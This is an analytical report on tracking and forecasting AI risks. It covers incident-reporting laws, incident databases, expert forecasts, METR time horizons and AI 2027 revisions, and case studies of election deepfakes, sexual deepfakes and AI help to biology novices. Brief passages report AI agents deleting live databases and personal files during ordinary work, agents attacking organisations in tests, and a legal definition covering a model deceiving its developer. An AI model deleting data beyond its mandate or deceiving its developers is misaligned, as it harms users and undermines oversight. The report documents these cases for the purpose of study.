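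| Scheme | What to report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Incidents, described by 29 criteria | Each country decides | Each country decides |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay. A voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
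| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring tools | The same kinds of serious incident | The authority in the country where the incident occurred | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread breach or critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days. If death or serious injury is imminent, within 24 hours to an appropriate authority |

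The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so for now its duty mainly concerns developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

None of these schemes yet gives the public a series of incident counts. AIM already uses parts of the OECD framework to label news stories, but the OECD is still developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. The AI Act does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive. California exempts its reports from public records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, or whether a company failed to report one when it should have.

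The reporting duties would also miss much of what the databases contain. If the Taiwanese gang had operated from California, SB 53 would probably not have applied, because its definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. In the EU, the losses might count as serious harm to property, but only providers of high-risk systems or models with systemic risk would have to report them, and ordinary voice-changing software is neither. Scams were the largest category in Atherton's roundups for February–April and May–July 2026, so a government that relied only on mandatory reports would see little of the most commonly recorded harm.

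Mandatory reports could still become a better indicator than news stories. The same companies would report under the same definition every year, whether or not a journalist covered the incident. If they also had to report how much customers used each model, a regulator could calculate the rate of incidents per use. But the number of reports might rise at first simply because companies were learning what the law required, just as error reports often rise when a hospital introduces a new reporting system.

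### Finding a new harm and measuring a known one

A single well-documented record can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had planned for. In May 2026 Atherton pointed out a cluster of seven cases in which AI agents and coding tools failed during ordinary work. Several had deleted live databases or people's files, and one deleted 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop. An IT manager can decide that an agent should not be able to delete the backups without knowing how often this happens. The database also revealed harms that later grew, such as sexual deepfakes, and company threat reports can do the same for misuse that never reaches the news.

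Old records can also help people prepare for a harm that has not yet reached them. The database has cases from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria in which advertisers faked an endorsement by a locally trusted doctor or public figure to sell a health product. A medical association elsewhere could use these cases to warn its members and the public. But three of the Croatian cases, from August to October 2024, only entered the database in early 2026. In November 2026 the Medical Chamber of Slovenia, Croatia's neighbour, reported another such video and said it had already seen the practice many times.

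More consistent classification would make the records easier to search and compare. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on reports from the AI Incident Database. Better labels would help separate fraud from privacy violations, for example, but they couldn't add incidents that nobody reported.

Researchers have to look for a harm systematically to find out how common it is. Podqi, a company that protects intellectual property, tested how AI chatbots answered shopping questions. According to AIM's entry on the study, Perplexity recommended fake or risky shops at a rate of 15%, ChatGPT 8% and Gemini 4%. Podqi has a commercial interest in the problem, so an independent group should repeat the test. If that group asked comparable questions every few months, it could show whether the chatbots were getting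 safer, even if the number of news stories about fake shops kept rising.

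## Forecasts: the International AI Safety Report and expert panels

Incident counts, usage records and test results describe the past. To prepare for a risk, a government also needs forecasts for the next few years based on those measurements. Some groups publish scenarios, while others give probabilities and dates. Several of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### The International AI Safety Report and its evidence dilemma

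The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), published in February, has the broadest official backing of any forecast. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, UK, commissioned the series, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. Governments could advise the writers, who had full discretion over the text. The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

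The International AI Safety Report separates risks that have caused documented harm from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. Incident records can support claims about the first group, but for the second, experts have to rely on capability tests and arguments about what the results imply.

AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly (extract on the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2026). The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may choose the wrong measures, and one that waits for proof may act too late.

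A small example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, that it would cause 100 units of damage, and that a safeguard costing 10 would prevent all of it. Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, and q is the chance that clear evidence arrives in time to install the safeguard, the expected cost of waiting is

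0.2 × [(1 − q) × 100 + q × 10].

The expected loss from waiting is 11 when q is 50%, slightly more than from acting now, but only 5.6 when q is 80%. Better tracking raises q, so it can make waiting reasonable where it would otherwise be reckless. The example assumes that the early safeguard works, but the other half of the dilemma is that it might not.

### Four scenarios to 2030

For the years to 2030, Bengio and his colleagues drew on the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which sets out four scenarios: progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises the fastest scenario as one in which AI systems match or surpass people at mental work that can be done remotely, and pursue broad strategic goals on their own.

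A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, while a scenario describes the outcome in enough detail to test a plan against it. Hospital managers who hear that there is a 20% chance of acceleration still don't know what to do. If they instead imagine that attackers can exploit a new software flaw within hours, they can check whether their staff could patch everything in time. They may also find that faster patching is worth paying for in all four scenarios, so they don't need to know which one will happen.

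The scenarios range from stagnation to superhuman performance and have no probabilities attached, so hardly any result in 2030 could prove them wrong, and they give little help to a minister deciding how much to spend. They would be more useful if each came with early signs that people could check every few months.

The 2026 data already show that progress did not stall in the first of the five years, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons both kept rising. It is harder to choose between continuation and acceleration, because the records of two leading companies favour different scenarios. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025,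 which is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The February edition came out two months before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the UK AI Security Institute's trends for AI hacking ability.

### How the expert panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit organisation, collects numerical forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. For comparison, it surveys about 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The public group consists largely of people who were highly engaged participants in earlier research, so the institute reweights their answers to match the US population.

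The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares ratings that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, the rise can't come from a change in who was surveyed.

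The spring survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, also included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which a model first reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

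### A year-end forecast nearly reached in May

When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year was 1.18 doublings higher, which implied a doubling about every seven months. That matched METR's original estimate from 2025, but METR had since measured a much faster pace.

On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, almost nine tenths of the growth that the median expert had expected by the end of December had already happened. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened, so the experts either underestimated how it would score or had not yet taken it into account.

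Later models have probably passed the forecast by a wide margin. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons using the rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. His comparison with OpenAI's and Google's own data implies an 80% horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's models in the autumn and about six for Google's. These figures are extrapolations, but as predictions of what METR's chart will show, they are about two to three times the experts' median.

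The November evaluation by Kinniment and colleagues complicates the comparison because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks after the panel made its forecasts. A higher value on the new tasks could come from better models or from a test that can now measure them. FRI will have to decide which version of the chart to compare with the forecasts.

The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. At the pace implied by their forecast for 2026, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median forecast for reaching that level was 2030. For it to take that long, the doubling time would have to lengthen from seven months to at least two and a half years as soon as 2026 ended. Some panelists may have expected an obstacle to slow progress on longer tasks. Others may have answered one question by extrapolating a trend and the other by intuition. If Naam's extrapolation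 is right, a model may already have reached eight hours.

### How far to trust the panel's probabilities

In an earlier FRI tournament, held in 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later compared some of their forecasts with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

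A common measure of such errors is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters 0.95. One bad miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is poor, because if 172 independent events each have a 2.3% chance of happening, about four of them should happen. Misses that mostly lean in one direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting.

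Experts seem to underestimate progress in AI capabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the current panel, reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that a model had solved one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says it took 88 hours. If mathematicians confirm the proof, the forecast was technically right, but the event came very early in the period. FRI itself acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

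These misses concern mathematics and software, where a program or a proof checker can score an answer. They are weaker evidence that the panel underestimates effects on jobs, health or crime, which depend on how people use AI.

Murphy and colleagues also measured where the spread in the experts' forecasts comes from. About half is disagreement between experts, and about half is each expert's own uncertainty. In terms of variance,

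total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts.

If each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the experts' central estimates also vary with a standard deviation of 10 years, the panel's combined forecast has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 years. Even if a government knew which expert was best informed, it would only reduce the standard deviation to 10 years and would still have to plan for a wide range of dates.

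### What the panel's 2050 means

In the same spring survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under FRI's strict definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

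The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% in about 2057. Averages over many people don't combine exactly this way, but "experts expect AGI in 2050" clearly overstates their confidence.

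Strictly, panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) words some questions this way because no test could settle them, but the wording has caused confusion before. In an early survey, people read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for 2030. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be rapid but expects 30% of the panel to call it moderate. The correct answer for "moderate" is then 30%, even though the forecaster gives that scenario no chance. FRI at first presented such answers as probabilities of the scenarios. It revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Critics also objected that even the slowest description assumed very capable systems, so a panelist who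 expected a plateau had no suitable option.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts much earlier dates. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes one imagined course of events in detail. The group's *Our first project* summarises the scenario: AI agents rise by 2026, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, follows in late 2027.

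In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander described this as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which would mean the group saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Many readers, though, took it as the group's central forecast.

The AI Futures Project has checked its own forecasts more openly than most forecasters. In February 2026 it published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario placed the intelligence explosion about two and a half years after publication. At 65% of the pace it would come in early 2029, and at 75% in the second half of 2028. The group may have graded itself generously, but both estimates still imply a later date than its own headline date.

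Its forecasts moved in both directions as evidence came in.

| Published | Change in forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts the full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |

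The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the December delay largely to assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. The August model, which the group again based partly on METR's time horizons, changed little. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as a system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The November milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is more demanding. A company has one when it would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI.

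The large change in November came from METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's estimates that AI alone multiplies the speed of progress by 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The February grading covered many kinds of prediction, while the November comparison covers only AI's effect on research, so progress can be slower than in the scenario overall and still be ahead of it on this measure.

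Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive forecast in the group, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate new dates.

| Method | Expected date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
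| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match an acceleration of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports. An error in either would shift several rows together. The employees' reports are also the same kind of evidence that METR considered very weak.

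The last method also takes the 1.7 as given, although METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration were 1.3 or 3. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If someone gave a large acceleration a 4% chance, and METR's findings were ten times as likely with such an acceleration as without it, the updated probability would be

(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29%.

The findings would have to be 24 times as likely for the probability to reach 50%. Lifland and colleagues could reply that a model doesn't deserve that much trust if it gave a 4% chance to something that then seemed to happen. They list possible faults in the model, but they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they call that part of the analysis highly preliminary.

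By contrast, forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, have recently moved later, after moving much earlier over the preceding years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that estimates based on such sites' definitions fell from 50 years away to five, which points to about 2030 when counted from 2025. By July 2026, Metaculus showed October 2032 for its stricter question and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". The stricter question includes a robotics test, which may explain some of the delay, since rapid gains in programming are weak evidence of when a robot will be able to assemble things.

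### Why the same data lead to dates decades apart

Much of the variation in forecasts comes from how the question is defined. The RAND review cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The second question also includes the time businesses take to adopt the technology. Even with the same definition, different wording can shift the forecast by 10 to 15 years.

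But different definitions can't explain the whole gap between FRI's panel and the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. That standard is at least as high as FRI's, yet the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered before METR studied Anthropic, so the next survey should show how much of the difference comes from new evidence.

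Forecasts also depend on how reliable forecasters require a model to be, since a model's 80% horizon can be a tenth of its 50% horizon. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster who dates AGI from the first impressive success will name an earlier date than one who waits until a firm could stop checking the results.

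The deepest disagreement is about what happens to the pace of research as AI does more of it. Suppose that a milestone is ten years away at the old pace and that research now runs at twice that pace. If v(t) is the pace after t years, with the old pace equal to 1, the milestone arrives at the time T for which

∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt = 10.

| What happens to the pace after today | Time until the milestone |
|---|---|
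| It doubles every year | 2.2 years |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 5 years |
| It halves every five years | 8.5 years |
| It halves every two years | Never |

All four rows are consistent with a measurement of "twice as fast" today. In the first, each better AI system speeds up work on the next. In the last two, the remaining problems get harder, or research runs short of something that AI can't supply. In the last row, progress never reaches the milestone because all future progress adds up to less than six years' worth at the old pace.

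Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, expect outcomes closer to the lower rows. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Patel argues for the upper rows by comparing AI research with mathematics, where AI suddenly became very good by persistently working through ideas that people had not had time to try. The comparison holds best for research problems with a quick, clear test of success. A training run can take weeks to produce a result, much longer than a proof checker takes.

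OpenAI's November figures offer some evidence on the size of the effect. In a survey of 101 research employees, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using AI agents. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the full team without them, the agents are worth about as much as two thirds more people. If labour and computing power count equally, as in the simple model used for Anthropic's polls, the agents would make research about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about computing power implies 1.2 times. Both estimates are well below 1.7, though they are based on opinions and come from a different company. Staff also reported that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models.

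In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also separates two steps that the AI Futures Project's model combines: automating AI research, and going from there to better-than-expert performance in every field. METR's evidence bears on the first step. The second may require data that nobody can collect quickly, such as the results of medical treatments. METR's report gives people who already expected that obstacle no reason to change their minds.

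This objection is strong against forecasts that AI will surpass experts at everything in 2027, but weaker against forecasts of automated AI research. Zvi takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and he advises against any plan that works only for a single date.

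### The case for tracking several indicators together

The RAND review gives similar advice. Its four authors had language models write the first draft, then checked and revised it. They treat forecasts as a way to choose which situations to prepare for. Military planners, for example, plan for a conflict without first agreeing on its probability. The authors also point out that few AGI forecasts have come due, so nobody can yet say which method is well calibrated. They want independent groups to test influential models as rigorously as others test climate models.

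They argue that yearly assessments are too slow if very capable systems could arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend following several leading indicators in real time, including time horizons, scores on benchmarks that developers can't see in advance, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. The purpose is to notice sudden changes, which a fitted trend line tends to smooth out.

The benefit of combining indicators depends on how independent they are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rapid gain in capabilities is coming, and each of three indicators is three times as likely to give a warning when a gain is coming as when it isn't. One warning raises the probability to 25%, and three independent warnings raise it to 75%. But if all three indicators rely on the same company's records, the probability stays close to 25% even after three warnings. A dashboard for governments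 should therefore include measures from different sources, such as outside tests, chip sales and records of real work at several companies.

The RAND researchers propose two examples of triggers that should make a government reconsider plans based on slow progress: an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Both could happen soon. At the latest pace METR measured, the best models would go from one-week tasks to two-week tasks by March 2027, and the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads would pass 50% in February if it kept rising at a constant rate.

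Officials have yet to settle the wording that will determine whether either trigger has been met. METR's week-long horizon refers to a 50% success rate, and Anthropic counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. Given the same data, a government that required 80% success, or no supervision, might wait years longer. Companies also have little reason to publish such figures alone, since a high number invites regulation and a low one may worry investors. The RAND paper therefore suggests that developers agree on a standard way to measure how much of their research is automated, through either voluntary commitments or an arrangement with governments.

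## Four risks: what was expected and what happened

A forecast of what AI will be able to do does not predict how much harm will follow. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI) to do great damage, but researchers who looked for it found little. Sexual deepfakes spread but got less attention. AI models matched expert virologists on a test years before most experts expected, yet a trial did not show that they helped beginners complete virology work in a real laboratory. In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, and nobody had regularly measured and published how often agents did such things.

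A simple formula helps to explain these differences:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year.

| What changes | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 1,000 | 4% | $2 million |
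| AI doubles it, and better checks at banks halve it again | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million |
| The checks still work, but AI makes attempts ten times as common | 10,000 | 2% | $10 million |

Capability tests mainly help estimate an attacker's chance of success, and only if the attacker faces the same obstacles as in the test. The factors also affect one another. For example, a cheap tool may attract careless beginners, which raises the number of attempts but lowers the average chance of success.

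### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. In March, *AI-Generated Deepfakes Undermine Election Integrity Worldwide* (2024), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, described deepfakes as a significant threat to democracy.

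These fears reflected a real trend, as fakes were becoming more convincing and cheaper to make. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made the recording needed 20 minutes and $1. If price had been the main obstacle, many similar calls should have followed, but PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which probably discouraged imitators.

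Before the British vote, TechInformed reported that the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) describes CETaS's next study, which covered that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections. There were just 16 confirmed viral cases by one count, and CETaS found no meaningful effect on the results. The US presidential campaign had far more viral AI disinformation, though still a moderate amount, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

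The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is the most detailed examination of individual cases. It covers every case in a database that WIRED compiled on the 2024 elections. In 39 of the 78, nobody had tried to deceive voters. For instance, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a copy of it to speak with people at campaign events. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

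Propagandists already had cheap alternatives to AI. In the US election, fakes made without AI, such as a recording slowed down so that the speaker sounds drunk, were seven times as common as AI-generated ones. Lower production costs also didn't help a fake reach more people or convince them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people look for claims that fit what they already think, so most additional misinformation competes for the attention of the same committed audience.

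Research on political advertising supports the same conclusion. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. If professional campaigns with large budgets achieve so little, a faked video from an unknown account is unlikely to change a national result.

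In the formula, AI made attempts cheaper but had little effect on the chance that an attempt would change votes. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted this before the elections, so they had a reputation to defend when they sorted the cases, but they also deserve credit for a correct forecast. Earlier alarm over the releases of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023 relied on the same reasoning about cheap text and also proved exaggerated.

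Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* objects that there is too little data to conclude that AI did not matter. This objection is strongest for small effects. A fake that reached a million voters and changed one vote in a thousand would shift 1,000 votes, which could decide a close local race. A survey of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so it could not detect a shift of a tenth of a point. The counts also miss fakes that circulated only in private messages. CREST's *Disinformation*, a summary of lessons from the 2024 elections, notes that researchers have hardly studied influence operations in conflict zones. The evidence is good enough to reject the predicted catastrophe, but not to show that AI had no effect.

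It also covers only one year. In late 2025, CETaS examined elections held that year and described AI-assisted scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. By April 2026, many US states had laws on political deepfakes, but The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most require only disclosure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubts that state legislators can keep up with such fast-moving technology.

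The number of people who ask chatbots about politics might be a better indicator of this risk than image quality, which is a poor one. *Don't Panic Yet* reviews experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's opinions, but the participants were paid, and a campaign would struggle to get most voters to have such a conversation. In a 2024 survey, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news. If that share became several times larger, voters would be seeking out these conversations themselves, and it would no longer be safe to assume that AI reaches too few people to matter.

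### Sexual deepfakes

The same trend towards cheaper and more realistic fakes was a much better warning for sexual deepfakes. A fake nude of a classmate can humiliate its victim even if only a few dozen people at one school see it and everybody knows it is fake. Its maker doesn't have to persuade millions of people or compete with other news. AI removed the main obstacle by making such images easy to produce. In the formula, attempts rose while the chance of success was already high.

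The International AI Safety Report (2026) states that sexual images made without the subject's consent are increasingly common and disproportionately affect women and girls. In a study it cites, 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in simulating the undressing of women. That figure shows whom the apps target, but not how many people use them or how fast the number of victims is growing. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) adds that systematic data on how common and severe the harm is remain limited for the vast majority of AI risks. The evidence shows that the problem grew, but is not enough to estimate a doubling time like those for compute or time horizons.

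The AI Incident Database had recorded sexual deepfakes before they became widespread, but public debate about deepfakes focused on elections. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that this focus diverted attention from other harms, including fake nudes of women in public life. These fakes can affect politics too, because a woman who expects such abuse may decide not to run for office. A study of whether deepfakes changed votes would not detect that effect.

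Nobody has measured exactly how attention was divided, so the argument that one worry crowded out the other is plausible but unproven. *Don't Panic Yet* concedes that concern about elections may have helped prevent the worst, and that overreacting to AI risks may on average do less harm than underreacting.

A repeated survey would have shown the trend more clearly than news stories, which depend on victims coming forward. Suppose researchers ask 2,000 teenagers whether anyone has made a fake sexual image of them, and 2% say yes. The 95% interval is about 1.4% to 2.6%. If 3% say yes in a second survey of the same size a year later, the rise is just large enough to be statistically significant. A school authority could then act on evidence of growth within a year. The survey would still miss victims who don't know that an image exists, so its estimates would be minimums.

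### Biological misuse

AI progress in biology came much sooner than experts had forecast. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

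Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists.

It will take a very long time to find out from epidemics alone whether the risk rose fivefold. If the risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 98.5% chance of five years without such an epidemic, and if it is 1.5% a year, the chance is still 93%. Researchers therefore have to test the steps that could lead to an epidemic. One important test is whether someone without training can use a model's advice to do the laboratory work.

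Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

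Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected predictions before the results were in, as they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
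| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts underestimated how soon a model would do well on a virology test, but they overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory. The virologists made the largest errors, possibly because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, though 17 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

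The participants' behaviour suggests why good test scores did not lead to success. Models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the trial, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

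A null result means the trial found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than showing there was none. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI had really raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would probably have missed it.

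Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks to get more information from the same participants. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of a positive effect at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less confidence than the planned comparison. But people with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The most likely explanation is a modest benefit that was too small for this trial to confirm.

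The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold improvement for beginners who used mid-2025 models for eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, or have the training to recognise a model's mistakes.

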